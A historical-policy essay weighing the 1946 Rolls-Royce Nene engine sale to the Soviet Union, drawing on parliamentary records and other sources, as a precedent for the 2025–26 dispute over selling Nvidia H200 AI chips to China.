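# The 1946 sale of Rolls-Royce Nene engines to the Soviet Union as a precedent for sharing frontier AI know-how with rivals

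## What the Soviet Union asked for in 1946 and what Britain sold

The Rolls-Royce Nene was a British jet engine that first ran in October 1944 and gave about 5,000 pounds of thrust, more than any other jet engine of its day. In 1946 and 1947 the British government allowed Rolls-Royce to sell the Soviet Union 25 Nenes and 30 Derwent Vs, a scaled-down version of the Nene. Soviet engineers copied both engines, and their copy of the Nene powered the MiG-15, the fighter that American pilots first met over Korea in late 1950. People have argued about the sale ever since, and it bears on the question of what the companies and governments now ahead in artificial intelligence can sell to rivals without giving up their lead.

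Many accounts get the terms of the deal wrong. HistoryNet, a popular history site, says Britain gave the Soviet Union permission to manufacture the Nene. Smithsonian magazine's *The Jet that Shocked the West* says the prime minister, Clement Attlee, offered to license production. The RAF Museum's *Mikoyan-Gurevich MiG-15bis* page describes a gift of a single engine.

In the spring of 1946 Moscow asked to buy some Nene and Derwent engines and asked for the right to manufacture them. In July the British government classed the manufacturing rights to all British jet engines as secret and refused to sell them to the Soviet Union. From the autumn it licensed the export of finished engines only. This sequence comes from a June 1953 speech by A. R. W. Low, a junior minister at the Ministry of Supply, in Hansard (1953), the official record of Parliament. Low was a Conservative attacking the Labour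 government that had approved the sale, and words like "madness" in his speech should be read in that light. But his dates agree with those Labour ministers gave the House in 1948 where the two accounts overlap.

### Two kinds of licence

An export licence is government permission to ship a finished product abroad. A manufacturing licence is permission to make the product, and it normally comes with drawings, production data and help from the licensor's engineers. Much of that help is know-how, the practical knowledge needed to make something work, including skills not recorded in drawings.

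The Soviet Union got crated engines without the manufacturing rights that other countries received. Pratt & Whitney built the Nene in the United States, Hispano-Suiza built it in France, and Rolls-Royce agreed to set up a factory near Montreal for the Canadian air force's trainers, as Ingenium's *Hold on to your shovel, it’s time to clear the snow!* recounts.

Some of the later confusion comes from the phrase "open list". Labour ministers defended the sale by pointing out that the Nene was no longer secret. John Freeman, a junior minister, explained in Hansard (1948) that the engine had gone onto the open list in the normal way, once its development had advanced far enough, and that refusing a licence would have gone against the export policy of the time. According to Low's speech in Hansard, anyone could publish the characteristics and performance of an engine on the open list, but the drawings,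 manufacturing data and know-how normally stayed secret. The Minister of Defence, A. V. Alexander, confirmed in Hansard (1949) that engines off the secret list remained under export control. So in the summer of 1946 anyone could publish the Nene's performance, but Rolls-Royce still needed permission to export the engine and could not sell foreigners the means of making it.

### How a turbojet works, and why the Nene mattered

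A turbojet makes thrust by throwing hot gas backwards. A compressor at the front draws in air and squeezes it. Fuel burns in the compressed air inside the combustion chambers, and the hot gas rushes through a turbine, a wheel of blades that turns the compressor through a shaft. The remaining energy drives the gas out of the tail nozzle as a fast jet. The first Derwent, a simpler engine than the Derwent V, had one compressor, ten combustion chambers burning a paraffin-type fuel, and a single turbine wheel, according to the Aircraft Engine Historical Society's *The Rolls-Royce Derwent Mk.1*, which draws on an Air Ministry manual. The turbine is the hard part. In the Nene, its blades have to keep their shape in very hot gas while the shaft turns more than 12,000 times a minute.

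The Nene used a centrifugal compressor, in which a spinning wheel flings air outward to its rim, where passages slow the air and so raise its pressure. Having a single wheel makes the engine sturdy but wide, and the Nene was just over four feet across. An axial compressor drives air straight back along the shaft through many rows of small blades, each adding a little pressure. Axial engines are slimmer and more efficient, but they have many more blades to get right. Smithsonian magazine's *The Comet Affair* notes the greater efficiency of the Avon, the axial engine with which Rolls-Royce followed the Nene. The Nene was the most powerful centrifugal engine, but Rolls-Royce was preparing to move to axial engines.

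That hardly mattered to Soviet designers in 1946, because their own engines, copies of the captured German Junkers Jumo 004 and BMW 003 axial engines, were so much worse. The National Interest's *How a British Turbojet Allowed Russia's MiG-15 to Fight the Air Force* describes the German engines as short-lived and too weak for the fighters that Soviet engineers wanted to build next. According to a history on the site Weapons and Warfare, the Nene had about double the thrust of any German engine, and Soviet-built jet engines in early 1946 ran for only 25 hours between overhauls. *Turbojet engines RD-500, RD-45* (Placha Hetman, 2020) gives a running time of 125 hours for the Derwent V. The MiG-9, the first Soviet jet fighter to fly, needed two BMW engines, while a single Nene could power a better aircraft.

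### From the request to the ban

According to Smithsonian magazine, Moscow ordered 20 Nene and Derwent engines in the spring of 1946 without first making an informal inquiry, and indicated that a refusal could hurt relations and put supplies of Soviet timber at risk. Placha Hetman, a Polish aviation enthusiast, dates the Soviet government's decision to allow the purchase to 17 June 1946. The chronology on the Soviet side depends heavily on this account, which cites no documents and so deserves less trust than the parliamentary record.

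Britain refused to grant manufacturing rights in July 1946. Rolls-Royce and the Soviet buyers signed a first contract in August 1946 and a second in March 1947, according to Harold Wilson, then President of the Board of Trade (Hansard, 1948). Rolls-Royce still could not ship engines when it signed the first contract, because the government had been withholding the export licence on security grounds for some months. The government gave way in the autumn, under Soviet pressure and for reasons of trade and diplomacy. George Strauss, the Minister of Supply, stated in Hansard (1948) that Rolls-Royce received permission to sell 10 Nenes in September 1946 and another 15 in March 1947. The contracts set a commercial price.

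A Soviet delegation visited Britain between those two permissions. Placha Hetman names three members: Artem Mikoyan, the aircraft designer for whom MiG is partly named; Vladimir Klimov, an engine designer; and S. T. Kishkin, a metallurgist. They stayed from 3 to 22 December 1946, and Klimov until 1 February, touring Rolls-Royce and six other firms, including Bristol, de Havilland and Metropolitan-Vickers. Their report reached the Politburo on 10 January 1947. It praised the reliability and long life of the two Rolls-Royce engines, and the heat-resistant alloy that the British had developed. According to Placha Hetman, Moscow secretly decided on 15 February to copy both engines. If that date is right, the Soviet government had already decided to copy them when Britain authorised the second batch of Nenes a few weeks later.

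It is harder to establish how much of the manufacturing Soviet visitors saw. Strauss told the Commons that two Russian inspectors had permission to check the final assembly, testing and packing of the engines between March and October 1947, which was normal procedure for a buyer (Hansard, 1948). According to popular accounts, seventeen Soviet engineers trained at the Rolls-Royce works in Derby that year to learn maintenance and repair. A fragment of British intelligence minutes, which History Commons reproduces without a date, casts doubt on this. The agreement apparently contained a clause admitting Soviet engineers to Rolls-Royce factories, which someone had inserted without consulting the Joint Intelligence Sub-Committee. The committee upheld its earlier decision to refuse them entry. One member remarked that such concessions would win little goodwill, while "there was something to lose".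 The refusal may have held, or other officials may have softened it later, so the Derby training remains uncertain.

Strauss's account in Hansard dates the deliveries from December 1946 to January 1948. According to Placha Hetman, the first shipment, of 10 Derwent Vs, did not leave for Murmansk until 21 March 1947, and a second, of 20 Derwent Vs and 15 Nenes, arrived there in November. These shipments total 45 engines, ten short of the official total, and the missing ten would all be Nenes. The September 1946 permission covered exactly ten Nenes, so the most likely explanation is that those were sent first, around the end of 1946, and that Placha Hetman's list omits them, though no shipping record cited in these accounts confirms it. Smithsonian magazine puts more than 50 engines in Soviet ports by the summer of 1947, which looks too early because the Russian inspectors were still checking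 engines in October.

The official answers agree that Britain sold 55 engines. Strauss gave the breakdown in Hansard (1949) as 25 Nene Is and 30 Derwent Vs. He repeated it in Hansard (1951), when MiG-15s were fighting in Korea and opposition members were calling the sale a blunder. Flight International's report of the 1953 debate gives 35 Nenes, but Hansard has 25 in the same speech, so 35 is almost certainly a slip. Some popular reference works give 40, which nothing in the ministers' answers supports. Wilson said the sale included the usual maintenance spares but no separate component parts.

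In another common version, Britain supplied the engines as part of a trade agreement, either in exchange for grain or to help secure the deal. Wilson denied this in Parliament (Hansard, 1948), saying that the Anglo-Soviet trade agreement dated from December 1947, well after both engine contracts, and did not include the engines.

Britain imposed the ban in March 1948, two months after the last delivery, so it stopped none of the agreed deliveries. Ministers were slow to explain why they had changed their minds. When a Conservative member asked Strauss that November, Hansard records him replying that one reason was "that we have not completed our inquiries". By February 1949 Strauss was ruling out the sale of any jet engine to the Soviet Union or any Eastern European country.

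Rolls-Royce never received a royalty for the copies. Placha Hetman dates the discovery of the unlicensed copying to 1958, when Whitney Straight, a Rolls-Royce executive, examined a MiG-15 in Beijing. But Low had described an almost exact Soviet copy to the Commons five years earlier, so 1958 can only be when the company gathered evidence for a claim. According to Ingenium, Rolls-Royce asked for a large sum in compensation, and the Soviet government ignored the request. Hansard (1977) records a member of Parliament still asking about unpaid royalties on engines "pirated" by Moscow. The minister replied that the events predated the current Rolls-Royce company and were not the government's responsibility.

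### Three stories about the sale

The best-known story about the sale has Stalin responding to the idea of the purchase with "What fool will sell us his secrets?" The wording varies. Ilya Grinberg, a historian of Russian aviation, gave it to Smithsonian magazine as "Who in their right mind would sell anything like this to us?", and *The USSR won an advanced jet engine from Rolls-Royce in a bet* (Stilwell, 2019) has "what idiot would sell us their jet engines?" The differences could come from separate translations of one Russian sentence or from seventy years of retelling. Neither Grinberg's version nor Stilwell's comes with a document or a witness. Stalin may well have said something of the kind, but it would be weak evidence about the deal, because Britain refused to sell the manufacturing secrets.

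Stilwell's title refers to the second story, which has much weaker support. In this story, Mikoyan visits a Rolls-Royce executive's house, plays billiards, and stakes the sale of the engines on a game. Stilwell's article dates from more than seventy years after the event and refers readers to a video for the result. Mikoyan did not arrive until December 1946, after Rolls-Royce had signed the first contract in August and received permission in September, so a game that month could at most have affected the second contract. No executive could have staked the engines, also, because they could not leave the country without a government licence.

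In the third story, Soviet visitors to the Rolls-Royce works are supposed to have worn soft-soled shoes so that metal shavings from the machine-shop floor would stick to them and chemists at home could analyse the alloy. One telling, in *Rolls Royce 100 years old today*, a thread on a British car forum, rests on the writer's memory of a television programme. If Placha Hetman is right, the delegation of December 1946 did visit Rolls-Royce, so somebody may have had the opportunity. The story may be true, but it would explain very little, because Soviet laboratories did not need shavings once they had whole engines, with finished turbine blades that they could cut up and test. Soviet factories also had trouble matching the alloy, which would be odd if shavings had given them the recipe.

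### What a leader in AI could share

Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, are distinct from the means of making them, just as an engine is. A company with such a model could therefore share several things.

Methods are the recipes for training a model. They cover its design, the preparation of its data, the training procedure, and the engineering needed to do all this at scale. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever holds them can run and modify the model. Chips are the specialised processors on which companies train and run models. Remote access means sending requests to a model that runs on its owner's computers and receiving its answers. A customer with remote access may also be able to use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

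## The view that the sale armed a rival and should never be repeated

Conservative MPs were asking about the engines by May 1948, four months after the last delivery. Peter Thorneycroft raised the matter first, and Brendan Bracken followed in July (Hansard, 1948). Patrick Donner was the most persistent critic. In November he told Strauss that the sale had saved the Soviet Union "years of research" (Hansard), and two weeks later he asked why the minister thought it his duty "to facilitate Russian re-armament" (Hansard). By February 1949 he wanted a general rule that Britain should keep its new jet engines secret as far as it could and sell them only to powers in "close, friendly and permanently harmonious relations" with it (Hansard).

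Donner was making a prediction, since nobody in the Commons could yet point to a Soviet copy. In November 1951 Nigel Birch, the air minister who answered for the new Conservative government, told the House that parts captured in Korea showed the MiG-15's engines to be copies of the Nene, some of them developed to give more thrust. William Shepherd, a Conservative, said the sale had "struck a real blow against the free world". Two Labour members disagreed. Emanuel Shinwell said that intelligence experts had told him the contrary, and Arthur Woodburn said that the Ministry of Supply's experts had thought the Russians could learn nothing new from the engines (Hansard (1951)). Both men had held office in the government that approved the sale, and both were reporting advice, while Birch was describing parts that experts had examined. A week later Birch conceded that United Nations forces had examined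 few crashed jets, because most of the fighting took place over enemy territory. None of those they had examined had an axial engine (Hansard).

### The American reaction

American officials objected to the sale before any of their pilots had fought a MiG. Robert Lovett, the Under Secretary of State, told the British ambassador that it was "not only unwise but unnecessary", and warned that another like it could damage relations between the two governments in other matters. Stuart Symington, the Secretary of the Air Force, complained that Britain had "placed economic factors ahead of any present or future military implications". Smithsonian magazine quotes both men without giving dates, but the ambassador left Washington in 1948, so at least Lovett's objection came before the Korean War. The magazine also quotes an American newspaper on Britain's part in the deaths of American pilots, and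 that quotation must date from the war years.

By then the sale was being used in arguments about aid to allies. In September 1951 Senator James Kem told the Senate that the engine of a captured Russian jet was British-made, and that America's allies were therefore still trading with Russia. According to a newspaper report of the time, *Attack On Britain By U.S. Senator*, a British Embassy spokesman replied that the engine was definitely not made in Britain. The spokesman was right, because the engine was a Soviet copy, but that was unlikely to reassure Kem's audience much.

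The most quoted American verdict came from General Hoyt Vandenberg, the air force chief of staff, who testified at the 1951 Senate hearings on General MacArthur's dismissal. Aviation Week (1951) quoted him as saying that the Soviets had an engine in the MiG-15 "superior to any jet engine that we have today", and the advantage in speed, climb and operations at altitude. Vandenberg was pressing for a larger air force, which gave him a reason to rate the enemy's engine highly. Still, American engine makers who knew the Nene well seem to have taken his claim seriously, judging by the magazine's headline on their reply, "Horner: Don't Belittle Soviets". Vandenberg also called the Soviet engine a marked improvement on the one Britain had sold. Pratt & Whitney had built the Nene under licence, so the superiority he described must have come largely from Soviet development work. For the critics, this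 makes the sale worse, because the Soviets improved the engine as well as copying it.

American officials soon cited the Nene sale when they objected to Britain's plan to export the Comet, the first jet airliner, with Rolls-Royce's newer Avon engine. They argued that Soviet agents would get hold of an Avon and copy it too. British ministers offered rules on where the engines could fly and who could maintain them, but unanimously refused to give Washington a say over sales. John C. Elliott, who led the American negotiators, privately admitted that his side was under pressure from the American aircraft industry, which had yet to fly a jet airliner. The fear that the Soviets would copy another engine was real, but it also suited Britain's competitors. The dispute lapsed in 1954, when Britain grounded the Comet after three had broken up in flight.

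### The MiG-15 in Korea

Robert Futrell wrote in the official history of the air force in Korea, quoted in Smithsonian magazine, that the MiG-15 "rendered obsolete every U.S. plane in the Far East". A pilot in a propeller-driven Mustang could only keep turning inside the attacker, drop to low level and run for home. The MiG was 100 miles an hour faster in level flight than the F-80C, a straight-winged American jet, and climbed away from it "as if it were anchored in the sky". According to the RAF Museum, the MiG climbed faster, flew higher and turned more tightly at altitude than any Allied jet of the time.

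Bombers suffered most. The B-29, the four-engined bomber that had carried the atomic bombs in 1945, depended on escorts to keep the MiGs away. Hanson Baldwin of the New York Times wrote that when MiGs got past the escorts, they shot down or damaged a B-29 "nearly every time". On 23 October 1951, nine B-29 crews on Okinawa received orders to attack Namsi airfield in North Korea, about 30 miles from a base with roughly 100 MiG-15s. Carlyn Beccia (2026) writes in *What Fool Will Sell Us His Secrets?* that ten of the thirteen men aboard one bomber died, and that another bomber got home with more than 500 bullet holes. She says the air force lost a higher percentage of its bombers that day than on any other mission, and that it then gave up daylight B-29 raids over North Korea. If so, the MiG forced the United States to abandon a way of fighting it had relied on.

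Only the F-86 Sabre, a swept-wing American fighter, could match the MiG-15. The Sabre was faster in level flight, and the MiG performed better at high altitude. Robinson Risner, a Sabre pilot who shot down eight MiGs, told a Soviet ace decades later that the Americans could not touch MiGs that stayed high enough but had the advantage below 20,000 feet. The MiG's heavy cannon suited attacks on bombers, but most historians think its gunsight was poor.

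The MiGs outnumbered the Sabres, but the American pilots were better trained. Risner once counted more than 120 MiGs above him when there were no more than 75 Sabres in all of Korea, and by 1950 Soviet factories were building over 200 MiGs a month. According to The National Interest, most Sabre pilots were veterans of the Second World War, while the Soviet pilots were competent but less experienced. Chinese and North Korean pilots, some of whom had to overcome poor schooling and malnutrition, flew a growing share of the missions from late 1951 and took heavier losses. By the end of the war the US Air Force claimed 792 MiG-15s for 78 Sabres lost in air combat, a ratio of about ten to one. Wartime claims usually exceed real losses, so the true ratio was probably lower.

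Although the Soviet side did not win control of the air, the copied engine gave it an aircraft that could fight on equal terms and drive off bombers, which was a large gain from 25 engines.

### One missing part

Low, the junior minister whose 1953 speech dates the negotiations, also gave the clearest version of the critics' reasoning. The Soviets, he said, had an airframe ready for a high-speed engine, and the copy of the Nene was better than any other engine they had. "Otherwise, why did they use it?" (Hansard (1953))

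A rival may have nearly everything it needs to build a weapon and still lack one component. The Soviet Union could design a good swept-wing fighter and mass-produce it, but it lacked the engine. The Spectator (1953) described the MiG-15 as simple, light and easy to maintain in the field, and none of those qualities came from Rolls-Royce. The Nene let the Soviet Union use all its other strengths immediately, so the engine was worth far more to Moscow than its price. British forces, fighting alongside the Americans in Korea, then faced the finished aircraft.

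On this reasoning, the standard Labour defence missed the point. Strauss repeatedly told the House that the Nene was off the secret list. That meant its performance was no longer secret, but it did not reduce a buyer's need for the engine.

George Wigg, a Labour member, had a better defence. He called it "historical nonsense and political dishonesty" to judge a decision of 1946 by the knowledge of 1953, because in 1946 the world was full of hopes of peace. Low answered that Churchill had foreseen the quarrel with Moscow in his "iron curtain" speech at Fulton in March 1946, but that shows only that some people expected Soviet hostility. The objections of Ernest Bevin, Labour's own Foreign Secretary, are more damaging to Wigg's defence. According to Smithsonian magazine, Bevin burst out "How mad we are!" at one meeting over the idea of selling. He also warned Attlee that Soviet copies might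 appear within three to five years, but the government went ahead with the sale.

The critics' case depends on how much time the sale saved the Soviet Union, which the British government put in 1953 at about two years. In May 1954 a formation of large Soviet jet bombers flew over Red Square with axial engines that looked more powerful than the Avon, so Soviet engineers did eventually build excellent engines of their own. The critics can accept this, because the Korean War ran from 1950 to 1953 and an engine that arrived in 1954 would have missed it.

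### The argument today

The same reasoning has returned in the dispute over selling AI chips to China. The Biden administration barred sales of leading-edge chips in 2022 and also cut off the tools for making them, as the economist George Magnus recounts in Engelsberg Ideas' *How the Nvidia saga hurts China* (2026). In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, could sell approved customers in China its H200, which was one generation behind its best chips. Trump had considered allowing a chip from the newer Blackwell generation, according to *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum.

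The American government takes 25% of the revenue from these sales, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's post *Acceleration or Autonomy?*. On 13 January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, put the decision into a rule. Until then the office's default had been to refuse such licences, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). It now reviews applications case by case for chips up to the performance of the H200 and a comparable AMD chip. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?* (2026) that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips.

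American critics warned that the chips would strengthen China's armed forces as well as its companies. Bonnie Jenkins, who oversaw arms control and international security at the State Department under President Biden, argues in *Selling Our Way to National Insecurity* (2026) that it is contradictory to build data centres at record pace to stay ahead of China while "handing China chips". She recalls that companies always pressed her department for looser rules, and thinks that this time the government gave in. She also expects other countries, whose own controls help American ones to work, to ask whether the precautions are optional. Symington and Lovett made much the same complaints about commerce and allies. Jenkins goes too far when she says that the government simply ignored its regulations, because it rewrote them, and her real objection is to the new rule. Magnus calls it naive to hope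 that access to good but not the best American chips will stop China developing its own.

The argument intensified in November 2026, with unproven allegations that Nvidia chips had reached China through a Singapore data-centre company, and that a former executive there, whom Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had dated, was a Chinese spy. Huang told lawmakers on 1 December that he did not believe she was a spy, according to Scripps News' *Lawmakers accuse Nvidia CEO of 'willful blindness' to national security risks* (2026). The chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee said his testimony showed "willful blindness", CBS News (2026) reported.

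Whatever happened in that case, smuggling is a different problem from the Nene sale, because Britain licensed every engine it shipped. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) add that Washington has tightened its policy since November, so the January terms may not last.

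Jenkins and Magnus do not use the Nene in their argument. Beccia, who writes popular history, builds her essay on it and takes her title from the remark attributed to Stalin. She knows that Britain kept back the manufacturing rights, but thinks this made no difference: "Unfortunately, the Soviets possessed screwdrivers." In 1951 Birch was asked what technical benefits the Russians had gained. He answered "substantial benefits", which was as much as he could conclude from the captured parts. Beccia's answer is "All of them". Her figures for the sale are right, but she also says that Britain sold the engines on condition that they not be put to military use. Smithsonian magazine mentions a similar promise, in the same passage that wrongly says Attlee offered a manufacturing licence, and neither Strauss nor Freeman mentioned any such condition when members pressed them to justify the sale.

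AI chips and the Nene help a rival in different ways. Twenty-five Nenes could have powered only twenty-five single-engined fighters. The Soviet Union got hundreds of MiGs because its factories learned to copy the engine. A Chinese company that buys H200s can use their computing power immediately, without copying anything, and it gets more with every chip. Critics who cite the Nene against chip sales are therefore extending the precedent from a small sale that taught the buyer how to build something to a large one that gives the buyer something to use. The extension may be justified if computing power is the one thing China's AI companies lack, as an engine was for Soviet designers. But the danger then depends on how many chips are sold, and quantity mattered much less in 1946. Low himself thought selling the engines was madness, but that selling the right to make them would have been "the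 greatest folly of all", and the January rule gives China no right to make the H200.

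## The view that a leader can sell and stay ahead

Britain ended the war deep in debt, and Attlee's government offered to sell any Royal Air Force aircraft to any country with the cash. According to Smithsonian magazine, the Air Ministry assured Attlee that it "did not worry about selling its best warplanes abroad", because British manufacturers were so good that the RAF would always outpace Soviet designs. Rolls-Royce was already working on engines far more powerful than the Nene, and the ministry reported that the company expected to keep "several steps ahead of any country" that bought from it. If that was right, Britain could earn foreign currency at little risk by selling an engine that Rolls-Royce would soon surpass.

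According to the magazine, these assurances came before the Soviet order of spring 1946. They concerned exports in general and compared British aircraft with what Soviet designers could build by themselves. Staying ahead would be harder if the Soviet Union had British engines.

### The dispute inside the government

Refusing the order was also risky, because Moscow had hinted that Britain would lose timber and goodwill if it did. Ministers were therefore weighing a Soviet engine that might appear some years later against shortages they already had. The hint about goodwill did not persuade Bevin, the minister who dealt most with Moscow, and his remark "How mad we are!" was directed at colleagues who were even considering the sale.

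George Wigg, the Labour member who later defended the decision, named Sir Stafford Cripps first among those responsible for it. Cripps had been ambassador in Moscow during the war and in 1946 was President of the Board of Trade, responsible for exports. His reasons are harder to establish than Bevin's, because Smithsonian magazine quotes Bevin but does not mention Cripps. In the magazine's account, Attlee felt he had to approve the sale despite the misgivings, which suggests he was giving way to pressure rather than sharing the Air Ministry's confidence. The historian Jeffrey Engel, in *Cold War at 30,000 feet*, places the sale within a longer contest between Britain and the United States for supremacy in aviation, which gave London another reason to want export orders.

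Bevin's warning that the Soviets might produce copies in three to five years was consistent with Rolls-Royce's promise to stay several steps ahead. The two sides disagreed about how much a copy would matter. If the company could keep its lead, a Soviet Nene in 1950 would be a copy of an old engine, and Britain could tolerate it.

Bevin also had less evidence than some later writers suggest. Smithsonian magazine supports him by citing three American B-29 bombers that the Soviets kept after emergency landings in Siberia in 1944 and copied in three years, down to the ashtrays. By that account, the copies were finished in 1947, after Britain had granted the first export licence. In 1946 a minister could still believe that Soviet factories would struggle to build a machine as demanding as a jet engine.

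### What Labour members said afterwards

The sale's defenders had to make their case after the MiG-15 had entered service. Wigg made their fullest attempt after midnight on 24 June 1953, when he had half an hour at the end of the day's business. A Conservative councillor from his constituency had told a party meeting that improvements made in British factories reached Russian engines within a month. The government denied this outright, and the councillor himself had called it hearsay. Wigg used the episode to defend the original decision, and Hansard records that Low, the junior minister, answered most of his points.

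Wigg began with secrecy, noting that the Nene was on the open list, that photographs of it were available, and that any air attaché in London could study it from the outside. Low answered that the list did not cover the drawings, but Wigg's claim was that the Soviets could not get the know-how "even if they got the engine", and he said that engineers with reputations to lose agreed with him. Low replied that a buyer could learn a good deal from a finished engine, and that the Soviets had produced an almost exact copy.

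Wigg also called the Nene obsolete. It nearly was by 1953, but when Britain licensed the first ten engines, the Nene had been running for less than two years and no other jet engine had matched its thrust. Wigg was judging 1946 by what he knew in 1953, which he accused the Conservatives of doing in the same speech. Low did this to some extent too. To show that Soviet intentions had been plain all along, he cited a speech that Bevin made in September 1948, six months after Britain had banned further sales.

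Emanuel Shinwell, Minister of Fuel and Power at the time of the sale, had made a different argument in July 1950. According to Low, Shinwell asked whether anyone could doubt that the Russians would have got the information anyway, from sources under their control. Low answered that "the fact is that they did not" and that they had learned it from the Nenes. That doesn't show they couldn't have learned it another way, since a government that already had the engines had little reason to try. But Shinwell offered no evidence that other sources would have worked as well or as quickly, and his argument would excuse almost any sale.

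Another Labour member, Julian Snow, interrupted to say that aircraft industry representatives had assured a parliamentary sub-committee that no technical secrets were lost. Low asked him for the passage. Snow could not give it, because Wigg would not yield any more of his half hour and the Speaker then called Low. The industry had made the sale and wanted to make others, so its assurance would have been weak evidence without the details.

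Wigg's most interesting argument was that the sale might have held the Soviets back. Without British engines, they might have gone on to develop the Messerschmitt prototypes they had captured in Germany, with results that nobody could know. The press had carried a version of this argument, claiming that the Nene diverted Soviet engineers from the German axial engines, the type with the better future. Low said he could find no justification for this claim, and no sign that any British expert had recommended the sale for that reason. The axial-engined Soviet bombers that flew over Moscow in 1954 support his view. Soviet engineers seem to have copied the Nene for immediate use while continuing to work on axial engines.

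Wigg had a stronger argument about the government's own exports. Britain was selling Nenes to Pakistan, and information about the engine was available through France and other countries. He called this "a calculated risk" that Britain had to take if it wanted to keep an arms industry, and he thought the Conservatives were in no position to condemn Labour for taking it. As Low pointed out, he confused the experimental numbers of later Derwent engines with their service numbers, but his general charge was fair. In the argument over exporting the Comet airliner, a committee of Churchill's cabinet wanted safeguards that would let Britain "reap the economic advantages of our technical lead". Anthony Eden, the Foreign Secretary, said the country could not afford to give up foreign currency if the security arrangements were adequate. Churchill's ministers would not sell to communist countries, which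 is a real difference from 1946, but their reasoning was otherwise much like Attlee's.

### Nvidia's version of the argument

Advocates of selling AI chips to China usually make three arguments together. Nvidia earns money from the sales and can spend it on designing better chips. Chinese developers keep writing their programs for Nvidia's chips, and the more they write, the harder it becomes to switch to another company's. Every order that goes to Nvidia is also one that Huawei or another Chinese chipmaker does not get, so the domestic industry has less money and fewer customers to learn from.

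Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, relied most on the third point. In May 2025 he called export controls a failure, and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95% to 50% in four years while Chinese companies gained skill and government support. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, stressed dependence. In July 2025, when the US government let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a weaker chip made for China, he said the idea was to sell the Chinese enough to get their developers "addicted" to American technology.

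The people who sold the Nene had no such plan. A jet engine does not tie its owner to the maker the way software does, and Wigg's point about the Messerschmitts was an afterthought. Attlee's government hoped to stay ahead while the Soviets caught up to an old engine. Nvidia and the Trump administration also hoped to slow the buyer's progress, a more ambitious aim that requires the buyer to cooperate.

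### What Beijing did with the offer

Beijing cooperated very little. In January 2026, when the United States formally cleared the H200 for sale, Chinese customs officers told agents that the chip could not enter the country, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. Chinese technology companies had ordered more than two million H200s. The government was trying to balance their demand against its wish to build a domestic chip industry.

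Washington also caused delay. Late in January China licensed some purchases by leading companies, but the State Department then held up the exports for a security review, and customers stopped ordering until they knew what conditions would apply, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chip Sales to China Held Up by US State Department* (2026). By May the Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, but no chips had been delivered. Quartz (2026) gives the limit as 75,000 chips per company. The Chinese government understood the argument that sales would keep China dependent. It had told companies to pause their orders, and according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*, the State Council, China's cabinet, was pressing a review meant to reduce dependence on American chips.

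Beijing partly relented in July. Companies could apply to buy H200s if they stated how many they wanted and why, and the total might come to fewer than 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Officials intended the chips for training models, where Chinese processors were weakest, and wanted companies to run the finished models on domestic chips. In Coco Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026), analysts said that Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" and was still set on self-sufficiency.

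A few days later Jeffrey Kessler, an American commerce official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, according to Lucy Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). The first sizeable deliveries came in August, about 10,000 chips each for ByteDance and Tencent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Luke James, in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026), judges that this was already too late for Nvidia because Chinese-made chips had cornered the market. He adds that most of each company's American-approved allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

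By early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that on 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

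Those two figures are hard to reconcile. If the $2.4 billion had paid for all 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000, a small fraction of the price of an H200. Kessler's testimony makes it unlikely that Nvidia had sold many of them before the summer. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stockpile as sold to China, or the estimate is too high.

Licensed sales to China brought Nvidia $2.4 billion, about 2% of its $115.8 billion revenue for the same quarter, which is weak support for the claim that sales fund the leader. A year earlier, when its data-centre sales to China were essentially nil, according to Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets* (2025), its quarterly revenue was $57 billion. It has since doubled that revenue with hardly any help from these chips. In the latest quarter it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, almost twelve times what it earned from the licensed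 Chinese sales. Larger sales would have brought in more, but a company that returns that much cash is not short of funds for research and, unlike Attlee's government, plainly does not need the money. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Harvey Jones, Nvidia's new chair, said "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace".

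The evidence on dependence is more mixed. Chinese companies still want Nvidia's products. By the end of October an unofficial seller was asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year before. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than three million of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card that export rules allow, at a total list price of over $35 billion. These companies might have become as dependent as Lutnick hoped if their government, fearing that outcome, had not rationed the chips.

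Too few H200s reached China to test the claim that selling them would starve Chinese chipmakers of business. The strength of Chinese chips in 2026 therefore can't show what large American sales would have done. But the episode does show that a seller cannot starve a rival's industry if the rival's government decides how much its companies may buy.

### The next generation has to arrive in time

The sellers in 1946 and 2025 both assumed that the leader's next generation would arrive before the rival could make use of the last one.

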